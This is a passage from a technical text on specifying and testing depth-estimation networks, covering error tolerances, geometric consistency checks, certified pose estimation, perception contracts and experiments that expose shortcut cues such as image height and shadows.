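A specification can also let the network fill in values that the images don't determine, provided that it flags them. Wong and colleagues distinguish places where disparity is undefined, such as the strip of wall that a post hides from the right camera, from places where it is ill-posed, such as a blank wall. They consider filling in both to be the proper job of learning, since a network can draw on its knowledge of other scenes. Without a flag, the value for a blank wall can't be distinguished from the value for a textured one. A network that marked every pixel "undetermined" would never be wrong, just as a matching that pairs nothing breaks no rule, so the specification limits the fallback by requiring an answer throughout the well-determined region.

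Whether a pixel lies in that region depends on the scene, and the images do not always reveal it. A highlight can look exactly like a spot of white paint in both views. A system may therefore leave the region without any sign in its input, so testers need to know the scene as well as the images.

### How much error to allow

The tolerance is easy to get wrong because, as the first stereo example showed, a pixel of disparity matters far more at 50 metres than at 10. A small disparity error Δd changes the depth by about Z²Δd/(fB), so the depth error grows with the square of the distance. The direction of the error matters too. For the stereo rig used so far, which has fB = 350, underestimating the disparity by one pixel at 50 metres gives a depth of 58.3 metres, while overestimating it by one pixel gives 43.8. The overestimate produces a smaller depth error and is safer for a car approaching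 an obstacle.

Suppose the car's designers want no surface to appear more than 5 per cent farther away than it is. The disparity can then be at most 1.67 pixels too low at 10 metres, but only 0.33 pixels too low at 50 metres.

The usual measures, such as end-point error, are not built this way. End-point error is the average size of the disparity error in pixels. A network whose disparities are exactly right at 97 of 100 pixels and off by 30 at the other three has an end-point error of 0.9. So does a network that is off by 0.9 at every pixel. The first network wildly misplaces a few points, while the second has a slight error everywhere, which at 50 metres can amount to more than 7 metres.

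KITTI, a widely used benchmark of driving scenes with laser-scanned distances, instead counts a pixel as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and also by more than 5 per cent of the true value. The error rate is the proportion of wrong pixels among those with a valid scanner reading. The last column shows the depths that count as correct under this rule for the rig above.

| True depth | True disparity | Depth if disparity is one pixel too low | Depths the KITTI rule accepts |
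|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 70 pixels | 5.1 m | 4.8 to 5.3 m |
| 10 m | 35 pixels | 10.3 m | 9.2 to 10.9 m |
| 50 m | 7 pixels | 58.3 m | 35 to 87.5 m |
| 100 m | 3.5 pixels | 140 m | 54 to 700 m |

Wong and colleagues measured error rates of 1.15, 1.33 and 3.27 per cent for three stereo networks on KITTI images before altering them. These are good results for nearby surfaces, but the three-pixel rule is a poor measure of accuracy on distant ones. Its strictness also depends on image size, because halving the width of both images halves every disparity and makes three pixels twice as large a share of the true value. The error rate also combines pixels from the well-determined region with pixels where the network's output is a guess. These limitations are tolerable when ranking networks, but a specification needs a tolerance derived from the intended use and separate scores for the two kinds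 of region.

### Checks that need no ground truth

Scanning every test scene with a laser is expensive, but testers can check some consequences of a specification using only the images and the model's outputs.

One of these is left-right consistency. Let d_L be the disparity map for the left image and d_R the map for the right. If a left pixel at x matches the right pixel at x − d_L(x), that right pixel should match it back:

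d_L(x) = d_R(x − d_L(x)).

Many networks output only the left map. Mirroring both images and swapping them puts the right image in the left position, so the same network can also produce the right map.

Correct maps can fail this check. Suppose the post from the earlier example, with a disparity of 70, covers columns 210 to 300 of the left image and columns 140 to 230 of the right. A wall point at column 200 of the left image has a disparity of 35, so its match should be at column 165 of the right image. The post covers that column, so the right map correctly gives 70. The two values differ because the post hides the wall point from the right camera. Left-right consistency is therefore required only for points visible to both cameras.

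Reprojection tests a model's output by measuring the same mismatch that image-consistency training uses. If a network was trained to reduce that mismatch, a low value on its training images shows little more than that the training worked. Blank walls and glossy surfaces limit both the test and the training.

Other checks change the input in a way that has a known effect on the answer. For example, enlarging both images by a factor of two should double every disparity. Wong and colleagues apply the same rule when they resize images, scaling the true disparities by the same factor as the width. Seshia and colleagues class such requirements as hyperproperties because they relate two runs of the network, so a single input and its output cannot show a violation.

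Moving the whole right image 10 pixels to the left should add 10 to every disparity. On the flat road, the disparity of the pixel 105 rows below the horizon rises from 35 to 45, so its depth falls from 10 metres to 7.8. The road in the altered pair looks exactly as the rig would record a ramp that climbs 1.5 metres over a distance of 35 metres. A network that relies on height in the image still outputs 10 metres, because the left image has not changed. This check therefore detects the shortcut without a laser scan.

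### The epipolar constraint

Feed-forward 3D reconstruction models also estimate the cameras, and their input images need not be aligned. The epipolar constraint still links two such images, but the epipolar lines need not be image rows. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses the constraint mainly to study the models' internal activity.

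Write an image point as x = (x, y, 1)ᵀ. A 3 × 3 matrix K holds a camera's focal length and image centre, so K⁻¹x gives the direction of the point's line of sight. The second camera is rotated by R and displaced by t relative to the first. If x₁ and x₂ show the same scene point, the two lines of sight and the line joining the cameras lie in one plane. In symbols,

x₂ᵀFx₁ = 0, with F = K₂⁻ᵀEK₁⁻¹ and E = [t]ₓR,

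where [t]ₓ is the matrix that takes the cross product with t. F is called the fundamental matrix. Given x₁, the equation describes a line in the second image, and x₂ must lie on it.

The number x₂ᵀFx₁ is a poor measure of error, because multiplying F by ten leaves the geometry unchanged but makes the number ten times as large. The Sampson error corrects for this:

(x₂ᵀFx₁)² / (a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²),

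where a₁ and a₂ are the first two entries of Fx₁, and b₁ and b₂ are the first two entries of Fᵀx₂. It approximates the smallest sum of squared movements that would bring the two points into agreement with F. For the aligned stereo rig, the constraint reduces to y₁ = y₂ and the Sampson error to (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If a match is two rows out, the error is 2, which is right, because each point has to move by one pixel. Its square root, 1.4, is in pixels. Bratulić and colleagues report that well-calibrated systems typically stay below 1 to 2 pixels, although the acceptable value depends on the resolution and the application. F must also have rank 2, because all the lines it defines in an image pass through one point. In practice, researchers accept an estimate whose smallest singular value is less than a thousandth of the largest.

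The constraint tests the cameras and the matches, but not the depth. In the aligned rig, every disparity satisfies it, because moving a match along its row does not affect y₁ = y₂. The test is meaningful only if the matches come from a separate method, because a model's own 3D points, projected through its own cameras, satisfy the constraint automatically.

### Why passing the checks is not enough

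A disparity map with the value 20 at every pixel is perfectly smooth, and it is consistent from left to right because every pixel leads to another whose value is 20. But it is false unless the whole scene is a flat screen 17.5 metres away. Reprojection reveals the error on textured surfaces but not on blank ones. A network that found the best single shift for the whole image and output it at every pixel would even pass the test in which the right image moves by 10 pixels.

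A wrong answer for the four dots can pass all these checks. When the dots are on the wall behind the opening, the correct disparity is 30. But an answer of 40 is smooth, consistent from left to right and able to rebuild the dots in the left image, and it rises by 10 when the right image moves. The checks are therefore necessary in the well-determined region but not sufficient. A failure there counts against the network, but a pass doesn't rule out that another answer would have passed too.

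Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, show what has to be added. Suppose that a known function φ turns the true answer a* into the data, X = φ(a*). The solution space S(X) is the set of all answers a for which φ(a) = X. Talak and colleagues attach two certificates to each output:

- Observable correctness: the output belongs to S(X), so it is consistent with the data and with what one knows beforehand.
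- Non-degeneracy: no two members of S(X) are as far apart as a small distance δ.

If both certificates hold, the output is less than δ from the true answer, because the true answer also belongs to S(X). Marr's argument for stereo has the same structure but requires a single solution. Talak and colleagues require only that all solutions lie close together, and they check this separately on each input. The guarantee still holds if one replaces S(X) with a larger set that is easier to compute, provided that both certificates hold for the larger set.

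Talak and colleagues applied the theory to an object of known shape, seen as a partial cloud of 3D points. A neural network finds labelled points on the object, a further step adjusts them, and the system calculates the object's position and orientation, or pose. It then tests whether the posed shape fits the cloud, and whether the visible part contains enough labelled points to determine the pose. If the visor of a cap is hidden, several poses fit, and the system withholds the non-degeneracy certificate, which is a working example of a fallback clause. They also trained the network further on its own outputs, using only those that fitted the cloud, and report that the share that fitted approached 100 per cent in many cases.

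In the dots example, which certificates hold depends on φ. If φ includes scenes with openings, S(X) contains both 40 and 30, so the system is right to withhold the second certificate. If φ includes only unbroken surfaces, 40 is the only solution, and both certificates hold even when the dots are on the wall behind. The theorem is still true in that case, but its premise that φ produced the data is false.

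Later work on certified pose has the same dependence. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) bound the camera's pose using an image of a known target, such as a stop sign or runway markings. They divide the possible poses into boxes and calculate in advance which pixels the target could cover from anywhere in each box. When an image arrives, they discard the boxes that could not have produced it and use the positions of the target's corners to narrow the others. The remaining set is guaranteed to contain the true pose if the camera model is right, the number of corrupted pixels is below a stated limit, and noise does not erase the target's edges. Because a set of every possible pose would also contain the true one, they prefer smaller sets.

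*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) also aims at a certified error bound, for images in which the target is fully visible. *CARD* (2026) cautions that the solution of a correspondence problem can be certified while its coordinates still depend on timing or on a particular camera's conventions. The relation clause therefore has to state the physical meaning of those coordinates separately.

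### Specifying perception without a model of the scene

Most perception tasks lack a known target. Seshia and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. In their example of an emergency braking system, they instead specify the behavior of the whole vehicle, which must stay more than a set minimum distance from any obstacle whenever it is moving.

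Their doubt applies more strongly to recognition than to depth. Nobody can write down which arrangements of matter count as a pedestrian, but the distance to a surface is a physical quantity, so the relation clause for depth is easy to state. The domain clause and the boundary of the well-determined region are harder. Seshia and colleagues also define semantic robustness, which requires that images rendered from similar scenes lead to similar outputs. Describing scenes instead of pixels is an advance, but a network that always gives the same output satisfies this definition.

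Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, take human performance as the standard. They showed images for a fifth of a second to about 2,000 people, who had to say whether each contained a car. Some images had been changed in one of eight ways, such as by adding frost or blur. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much change people tolerate, and derived two requirements for changes within that range. "Correctness-preservation" requires that accuracy not fall, and testing it requires true labels. "Prediction-preservation" requires the system's answers to stay about as consistent as they do under barely visible changes, which can be tested without labels.

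None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though several came close on prediction-preservation. These failures are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem, because uncertainty in the estimates can cause a failure. For one classifier under added noise, accuracy fell by an estimated 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The test requires the fall plus 1.645 standard deviations to be zero or less. With that much uncertainty, a classifier whose accuracy did not change would also have failed.

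Human performance is a less suitable standard for depth. People do not ordinarily report distances in metres, and they misjudge the two nails, so a network that copied them would make the same mistake. Prediction-preservation also has a well-known loophole, since a system that always answers "car" satisfies it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes another way to specify a property that nobody can write down, which is to train a second network to stand in for it. Regulators might supply such "specification networks" as references. Using one makes formal checking possible but leaves the assumptions about the world unstated. If both networks learned from similar images, they may rely on the same shortcut and agree when both are wrong.

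Perception contracts derive the tolerance from what the controller needs. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted readings. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means that the perception system's reading falls within M(x) in every state and environment covered. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted reading it receives. Together they imply that the real vehicle is safe, as long as the contract covers every state the vehicle can reach.

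Li and colleagues estimate M from samples, because they treat the perception system as a black box. If a fraction p̂ of n samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true fraction is at least

p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n).

Being 99 per cent sure of being within one percentage point takes about 23,000 samples. Strictly, the bound applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn. The algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a fresh set would be safer. The bound also assumes that the samples come from the distribution met in use. If the contract is not good enough, the algorithm narrows the range of environments until it finds one in which the system is safe, which in effect gives the domain clause, or until it finds a counterexample. For an automated landing system that guides an aircraft in from 2,300 metres, it identified conditions for a safe touchdown and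 found that a low sun could lead to a violation.

A contract is hard to use in operation because the true state is unknown. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore maps each reading to its likely error. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, similarly reverse the contract to find every state that could have produced a reading. For example, if readings are within 10 per cent of the true distance, a reading of 22 metres could come from any distance between 20 and 24.4 metres, and a cautious cruise control acts as if the distance were 20 metres. In simulated driving, their method prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened journeys by 2.8 per cent on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 violations may be due to imperfect conformance.

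A contract specifies how large an error may be, but not why the readings are accurate. Two networks with the same errors on the sampled states get the same contract, even if one matches the images and the other measures height below the horizon.

### Which tests can separate a constraint from a correlation

To distinguish those two networks, a tester has to choose scenes by whether the natural constraint and the familiar correlation hold in them. The table uses the rig on the road again. The natural constraint is that the markings in the images belong to the surface in view, as they do on matte surfaces. The familiar correlation is that the surface is at road level. The true distance is 10 metres in every cell.

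| | Familiar correlation holds | Familiar correlation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural constraint holds | Dry, flat road. Matching gives 10 m; image height gives 10 m. | Underside of a trailer, half a metre up. Matching gives 10 m; image height gives 15 m. |
| Natural constraint fails | Mirror-like puddle on the road, reflecting a wall 20 m away. Matching gives 20 m; image height gives 10 m. | The same puddle on a platform half a metre high. Matching gives 20 m; image height gives 15 m. |

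Testing on the trailer distinguishes the networks because only matching gives the right answer there, whereas testing on the dry road does not, however many pictures of it a benchmark contains. The puddle on the road also distinguishes them, but there a correct answer of 10 metres is evidence that the network did not rely on matching. A network that did rely on it will make a predictable error. Both methods are wrong on the platform, so scoring answers as right or wrong does not distinguish the networks, but the sizes of their errors still differ.

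Three of the four cells are therefore informative if the tester records the output itself. An answer between the two predictions, such as 12 metres for the trailer, would suggest that the network combines both sources. A correct answer for the trailer rules out only reliance on the correlation that the tester chose to break, since the network might still have judged the distance from the size of the wheels.

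## Experiments with images that isolate one source of information

Researchers have run real experiments with the same design as the imagined trailer test. Some remove the familiar correlation, as in a random-dot stereogram. Others make it conflict with the natural constraint, for instance by painting a picture of a hole on a flat wall. Others vary one of two sources of information that normally change together and hold the other fixed, as an influential early study of single-image depth networks did.

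### Distance from a point on the ground

That study concerned a rule that the trailer example used without deriving. Suppose an object rests on flat ground and the camera is at height h. The point where the object touches the ground is then h below the camera. If the camera faces the horizon, this point appears fh/Z rows below the middle of the image. A small tilt of the camera slides the whole picture up or down, horizon included, so the rule has to measure from the horizon. Let y be the row of the ground-contact point, counted downwards, and y₀ the row of the horizon. Then

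y − y₀ = fh/Z, and so Z = fh/(y − y₀).

(Tilting also changes the scale a little, by about 0.1 per cent at 3 degrees.)

With a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera 1.65 metres above the road, roughly the values for the car that recorded KITTI, an object that touches the road 60 pixels below the horizon is 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 metres away. If the car then pitches enough to move the horizon by 10 pixels, but y₀ keeps its old value, the estimated distance to the same object becomes 23.8 metres when the nose dips and 17.0 metres when it rises.

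The rule has the same form as Z = fB/d, with the camera's height in place of the distance between two cameras. For the stereo rig described earlier, fh is 1,050 and fB is 350, so a one-pixel error in the ground-contact row causes only about a third as much depth error as a one-pixel error in disparity. Height in the image is therefore an excellent depth cue on a flat road with a known horizon, and training that rewards accuracy on such roads will tend to favour it.

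The rule's most general assumption is that heavy objects rest on something, which follows from gravity. Flat ground is a weaker regularity, and the values of h and y₀ are specific to one camera on one car. On ordinary test images, a network that uses geometry by locating the horizon in each image is almost indistinguishable from one that uses a familiar correlation by relying on the horizon's usual row.

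### Position and size, varied separately

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, altered photographs of roads and measured how neural networks' depth maps changed. The first version of the study covered only MonoDepth, and the final version also covered SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. MonoDepth learned from stereo pairs, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner from video, and Semodepth partly from measured depth.

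Apart from position, the cue most likely to help on KITTI is apparent size. An object of true height H that spans s rows of the image is at a distance of fH/s, so a network that recognised cars and had learned their usual height could use this formula. To separate the two cues, van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty lanes in others. They then simulated moving each object away, in steps of a tenth of its original distance, until it was three times as far. In one set of images, both position and size changed as they would in reality. In a second set only position changed, and in a third only size changed.

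The table applies this to a car that starts 19.8 metres away and moves to three times that distance.

| Test images | Ground contact below horizon | Size in the image | Distance from position | Distance from size | The networks' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both change | 20 pixels | One third | 59.4 m | 59.4 m | Close to the true distance, except LKVOLearner's, which were too high |
| Position only | 20 pixels | Unchanged | 59.4 m | 19.8 m | Followed position roughly |
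| Size only | 60 pixels | One third | 19.8 m | 59.4 m | Did not change |

Van Dijk and de Croon's conclusion that all four networks ignore the apparent size of known obstacles in favour of their vertical position is slightly too strong. If size had no effect, the results would have been the same whether position changed alone or together with size. When only position changed, three networks overestimated the distance, Semodepth underestimated it, and MonoDepth's estimates became more scattered. Van Dijk and de Croon acknowledge that removing the size information changes the networks' behaviour somewhat.

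The size-only images are described as providing only apparent size, but they also show the object's position, which indicates that its distance has not changed. The result therefore shows that the network relies on position when the two cues disagree. Testing whether a network can use size without the position cue would require objects whose ground contact is hidden, such as a car behind a low wall.

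The networks were not obviously wrong. If a very small car stood at the original distance, a camera would record a car at a third of the usual size, touching the road at the same place, and the networks' answer would be correct. To produce the same image, a normal car 59 metres away would have to hang below the road surface. Preferring position over size therefore agrees with a real natural constraint, that objects rest on the ground. If the networks use a shortcut, it must be in how they deal with the camera.

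### Tilting the camera

If the networks find the horizon in each image, tilting the camera should do no harm. To test this, van Dijk and de Croon needed to read the horizon that a depth map implies. Combining Z = fh/(y − y₀) with d = fB/Z gives

d = (B/h)(y − y₀),

so on a flat road disparity increases in a straight line with the row, starting from zero at the horizon. They fitted such a line to the road in each map and extended it to zero disparity.

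In unaltered KITTI images, the horizon moves by about 10 pixels either way as the car pitches and bounces. MonoDepth's implied horizon moved with it, but the regression slope was only 0.60, where 1 would mean full correction and 0 would mean the network assumed a fixed camera. Errors in the laser measurements of the true horizon could also have lowered the slope, so van Dijk and de Croon ran a second test with exactly known shifts. They cropped each image at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below centre, which approximates a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees. All four networks detected the shift but underestimated it. MonoDepth's slope was 0.71, so it left a little under a third of the tilt uncorrected.

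With a shift of 30 pixels, that remainder is about 9 pixels. If MonoDepth used the same horizon for cars as for the road, the car at 19.8 metres would appear at about 23.2 or 17.3 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. The measured disparities of obstacles did change with the cropping, although the distance in pixels between an obstacle and the horizon stayed the same. When the crops were rotated by up to 10 degrees to imitate a camera leaning sideways, every network similarly detected the lean but underestimated it.

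Tilting the camera does not break any of the physical regularities that the rule depends on. Part of these networks' accuracy on KITTI therefore relies on a correlation that exists because the camera is fixed to a car, and that disappears when someone moves the network to a drone or a taller vehicle.

### The shadow under the car

A network can estimate the distance to any object from where it meets the road in the image, even if that kind of object is missing from the training images, provided the network can find that point. When Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth's depth map showed mostly flat road in their place.

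To find out what cars had that fridges lacked, they changed one property at a time. Changing the colours hardly affected accuracy. MonoDepth's average error on KITTI was 12.4 per cent of the true distance for normal images, 13.0 per cent for greyscale and 12.8 per cent for false colours. The error rose to 24.4 per cent when they replaced each object with the flat average colour of its class. The network still detected a car when its middle was removed, but removing its side or bottom edges disrupted detection. They then varied the bottom edge of a simple shape pasted into 60 scenes. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10 per cent of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not have this effect, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly.

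Almost every car in KITTI has a dark band of shadow beneath it. When van Dijk and de Croon added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. Relying on the shadow is a clearer shortcut than the preference for position, because a fridge on a road is solid and rests on the ground, yet the network needed a feature typical of cars to detect it.

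*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (2023) repeats several of these experiments on DPT, a transformer network. DPT still relied on the ground-contact point, but less than MonoDepth did, and size contributed to its accuracy. Changing size alone was again not enough to make the estimated distance grow properly. DPT followed changes of pitch more closely than MonoDepth did and detected the fridge without a shadow. When the image showed only the inner part of a car, without its lower edge, both networks placed the car 2 to 4 metres too far away, as expected if they treat the lowest visible edge as the ground-contact point.

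Van Dijk and de Croon suggested two possible causes for their findings: too little variety in the training images, or a property of convolutional networks, whose response to a pattern changes with the pattern's size but not its position. Results from DPT cannot show which explanation is right, because DPT differs from MonoDepth in both architecture and training data. Before its training on KITTI, DPT was trained on a larger collection of images taken with many cameras.

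### Random dots

A stereo network receives two images but may make too little use of the second. Random-dot stereograms test for this because they contain no road, horizon, shadow or familiar object, so a network can recover their depth only by matching the two images.

Zhong, Loop and colleagues (2020), in *Displacement-Invariant Cost Computation for Efficient Stereo Matching*, made 2,000 such pairs and used 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. They compared their own network with MADNet, an earlier network that they think infers disparity largely from context. For each candidate disparity d, their network lines up the features of the left image with those of the right image shifted by d and scores how well they match, using the same weights for every d. If this stage ignored the right image, all candidates would get the same score, so the design encourages the network to match the two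 images. A final stage refines the result using the left image, and the network could still learn a shortcut there.

| | MADNet | Zhong and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| End-point error (pixels) | 51.21 | 1.02 |
| Pixels wrong by more than 1 pixel | 99.42% | 5.45% |
| Pixels wrong by more than 3 pixels | 98.26% | 2.93% |

The gap is very large, but the networks differed in training as well as architecture. Both had 200 further passes of training on random dots. Zhong and colleagues trained their own network with the correct disparities, but trained MADNet, which is designed to adapt without labels, only on image consistency. On random dots, almost every wrong disparity rebuilds the left image about equally badly, so the mismatch gives little indication of which way to adjust the estimate. This could explain much of MADNet's failure, regardless of its architecture. A fairer comparison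 would train both networks with labels, or both without.

The tuning also limits what the success means. It shows that Zhong and colleagues' network can learn to match, but the tuned network is no longer the one that someone would put in a car. A network that passed without ever having met random dots would provide much better evidence that it also matches on roads. An untuned failure would be harder to interpret, because the network's early layers might simply respond poorly to such strange textures. Zhong and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which an influential network called DispNet failed random-dot tests, and networks that compare features across all disparities passed easily. (They also report that their own network transfers to unfamiliar photographs somewhat better than a version of that kind.)

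Removing every cue except disparity still leaves open how a system processes disparity. Liu, Lu and Kang (2026) make this point in *Old Matches, New Frames* with mathematical models of human stereo vision, not with learned networks. They consider moving displays that replace all the dots at regular intervals, and ask how long a match should count after its dots have gone. In one model, the visual system checks whether the current images still support the disparity it selected earlier, while in a rival model it checks whether they support whichever disparity fits best now.

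On all of Liu and colleagues' standard displays, the earlier winner was still the best fit, so the two models made exactly the same predictions. The 240 accuracy scores from ten people therefore could not distinguish the models, and more data from the same displays would not have helped. Liu and colleagues then designed a display in which the left eye's images stay as they are and the right eye's change halfway through, so that the target jumps to the opposite depth. On this display, the models differ by up to 7.1 percentage points in the predicted probability of a choice. But for more than half of the parameter settings that fit the human data, the difference is at most one point, and making the switch 50 milliseconds earlier or later reduces the maximum difference to 1.2 points. So far they have only simulated the experiment. In tests of networks, too, rival predictions must differ by more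 than the noise to be distinguished.

### Painted holes and printed pictures

Unlike random dots, a hole painted on a wall supplies a false cue. The wall is matte, textured and smooth, so two images of it determine its true shape, but the painting's shading and perspective indicate a hole.

*Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MonoTrap, a dataset of 26 real scenes of this sort. Flat patterns imitate holes in walls and floors, or transparent surfaces with objects behind them, and a laser-based depth camera measures the true depth. The average errors, as a percentage of the true depth, were as follows:

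| Model | Input | Error | Error with a fit that resists outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything v2 | One image | 53.5% | 27.9% |
| DepthPro | One image | 47.8% | 20.8% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two images | 5.0% | – |
| Stereo Anywhere | Two images, plus single-image depth maps | 3.5% | – |

The last column matters because Bartolomei and colleagues treated the single-image models' depth maps as correct only up to an unknown scale and offset, and chose the values that best fitted the measured depth. If a map contains a false hole, an ordinary least-squares fit distorts the rest of the scene to accommodate it. The errors fell by about half with a fit that disregards outliers, so much of the apparent error came from the scoring.

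Bartolomei and colleagues say that comparing the two families of model is not the main purpose of the test, and it would be a poor contest because the two receive different information. A single photograph of a well-painted hole is compatible with both a real hole and a flat wall, so it lies outside the well-determined region for a single-image model, which has given the likelier answer. The specification's fallback clause requires a flag or a range of depths in such cases, and a plain depth map provides neither. A stereo network receives two views, which can distinguish a real hole from a flat wall, so the same ambiguity does not excuse its errors.

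Stereo Anywhere is the most interesting entry because it receives both sources of information. It combines stereo matching with depth maps from Depth Anything v2. Those maps are badly wrong on these scenes, yet Stereo Anywhere's error is slightly lower than that of RAFT-Stereo, the matching network it builds on. Bartolomei and colleagues found that the synthetic training images alone did not teach the network when to rely on each source, so they corrupted one source or the other in parts of those images, in effect training it on conflicts between the two. They shifted the source, added noise to it or blanked it out, and sometimes replaced the single-image depth map with the true one.

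Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected a much larger set, with almost 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images. It covers paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. Most of it is for training. The test set has 617 real frames from 72 scenes and doesn't include holograms or mirrors.

For most of the training videos nobody had measured the depth, so Yao and colleagues constructed it from a natural constraint. They took the depth map from Depth Anything v2, marked the illusion by hand, and assumed that it lay in the same plane as a neighbouring area of wall, floor or screen. This can be done without knowing the cameras' details. A plane satisfies aX + bY + cZ + e = 0. Dividing by Z and substituting x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z and d = fB/Z gives

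(a/f)x + (b/f)y + (e/fB)d + c = 0,

which is again the equation of a plane, now in x, y and d. They fitted it to the neighbouring area and read off the disparities for the illusion.

| Model type on the 617 test frames | End-point error (pixels) | Wrong by more than 3 pixels | Wrong by more than 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single-image models, fitted to the true depth | 4.4 to 5.7 | 35 to 51% | 25 to 40% |
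| Feed-forward 3D reconstruction (DUSt3R, VGGT) | 6.2 to 6.7 | 45% | 37% |
| Five stereo networks | 1.6 to 2.4 | 13 to 16% | 3 to 7% |
| Yao and colleagues' combined model | 1.8 | 16% | 4% |

The stereo networks again did best. Their error rate drops steeply between the 3-pixel and 5-pixel thresholds. Some of the smaller errors may be in the reference depth, which Yao and colleagues projected from a second, lower-resolution camera and partly filled in.

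Surprisingly, DUSt3R and VGGT did no better than models that work from one image, even though they can use several views and so had the information needed to reject the illusion. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues, which is probably partly right. But these models are also not told the distance between the cameras, so an error in overall scale would count against them, and they have to estimate the camera positions, which are given to a stereo network. It is also unclear how much training explains the differences. Yao and colleagues write that they fine-tuned models on their illusion images before testing, but it is unclear from their main text which of the compared models this includes. The pattern changes on glass and mirrors, because matching between views is misleading there.

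### Which cues a model contains, and which it uses

Conflict tests measure what the output follows. *DepthCues* measures something else, though it is easy to read its results as an answer to the same question. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, took 20 large vision models, froze them, and trained a probe on each, a small model that tries to read a given quantity from the larger model's internal activity. There are six tasks, one for each cue that people use to judge depth with one eye:

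- Elevation: find the horizon line.
- Light and shadow: decide whether a shadow belongs to a given object.
- Occlusion: decide whether something partly hides an object.
- Perspective: find the point where parallel lines converge.
- Size: decide which of two objects is larger in reality.
- Texture gradient: decide which of two patches on a textured plane is nearer.

Only the last task uses images made to isolate a cue. Danier and colleagues rendered a flat textured surface and randomly flipped the images, so that the higher patch was not always the farther one. The other tasks use ordinary photographs, on which a probe may succeed indirectly. For example, it can often identify the larger of two objects by recognising one as a lorry and the other as a pedestrian.

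Depth Anything v2 came first overall. DINOv2, which learned from photographs without depth labels, and the image generator Stable Diffusion were in the top five. No model did well on all six tasks, and recent models trained on single images were weak on texture gradients. Models that did well on the benchmark also tended to estimate depth well, and fine-tuning a model on the six tasks improved its depth estimates.

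Danier and colleagues point out that a prediction can violate a cue even though the model contains the cue. Conversely, a network can carry information that its depth output does not depend on, so a probe might read the true sizes of cars from MonoDepth's activity without contradicting van Dijk and de Croon. The correlation with depth accuracy doesn't show that the output depends on the cues, since better models may be better at most things. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence, but it shows that learning the cues helps, and the original model may still have made little use of them.

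### Whether artificial images are a fair test

An engineer might object that these tests are unfair. A car will never encounter a field of random dots on the road, and a network that fails on images unlike its training data may have failed only because they are unfamiliar.

A specification covers any image that meets its conditions, however unusual the image looks. Marr's argument about a randomly painted surface applies to any sufficiently detailed random-dot pair, so a network that gets such a pair wrong does not meet the specification. Testing with MonoTrap is even easier to defend, because its scenes are real walls and floors captured by real cameras.

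Pasted objects are more open to the objection. An altered photograph is a fair test only if some scene in the domain could have produced it. A fridge with no shadow may not meet this condition, since objects standing on a road nearly always darken the ground where they touch it. But a dark band 13 pixels thick is characteristic of cars, which have a gap beneath them, and DPT's success shows that the shadowless picture contained enough information. As a control, Van Dijk and de Croon also pasted in cars whose size and position both changed correctly. Three of the four networks estimated the distance well, so pasting itself did not disturb them.

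The reply doesn't establish that a network works the same way on ordinary images as on strange ones. A failure on random dots shows that the network breaks the specification, but the network might still use matching on ordinary images and fail on the dots because of their odd texture. Graded changes are more informative here than single failures. Strange images can't easily explain the result of the pitch experiment, where the crops were ordinary pictures of roads and the implied horizon moved steadily with the crop, by a consistent fraction of the true shift.

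The designers can also narrow the domain clause, for example to road scenes in which every obstacle casts a shadow. This is legitimate if they write down the restriction before the test and tell the people who will use the system. Otherwise they could dismiss any failure by saying that the specification never covered that image.

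## Correct outputs where the assumed regularity is missing

A network can give the right answer even when the natural constraint in the specification could not have led it there. Sometimes the constraint holds in the scene but the system has no means of using it. For example, a program that only looks up stored shapes cannot use the shading and perspective in a photograph, however much information they contain. Success by such a system casts doubt on the test, which evidently did not require the constraint. In other cases, the scene breaks the constraint, as a mirror does for stereo matching. Success on such a scene may mean that the system uses information the specification leaves out.

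### Looking up a shape instead of reconstructing it

Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, studied networks that take one image of an object and output its complete 3D shape, including the side facing away from the camera. They distinguish reconstruction, which works out the shape from image cues such as shading, texture and perspective, from recognition, which identifies the object and supplies a ready-made shape. To find out how well recognition works by itself, they built two systems that can't do reconstruction.

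They used ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D computer models, with all 55 of its object classes. They assigned 70 per cent of the shapes to training, 10 per cent to validation and 20 per cent to testing, and rendered each shape from five viewpoints. All the shapes in a class had the same standard orientation. The systems were as follows:

- Published networks: AtlasNet, which assembles a surface from patches; OGN, which fills a grid of cells; and Matryoshka Networks, which combine nested depth maps.
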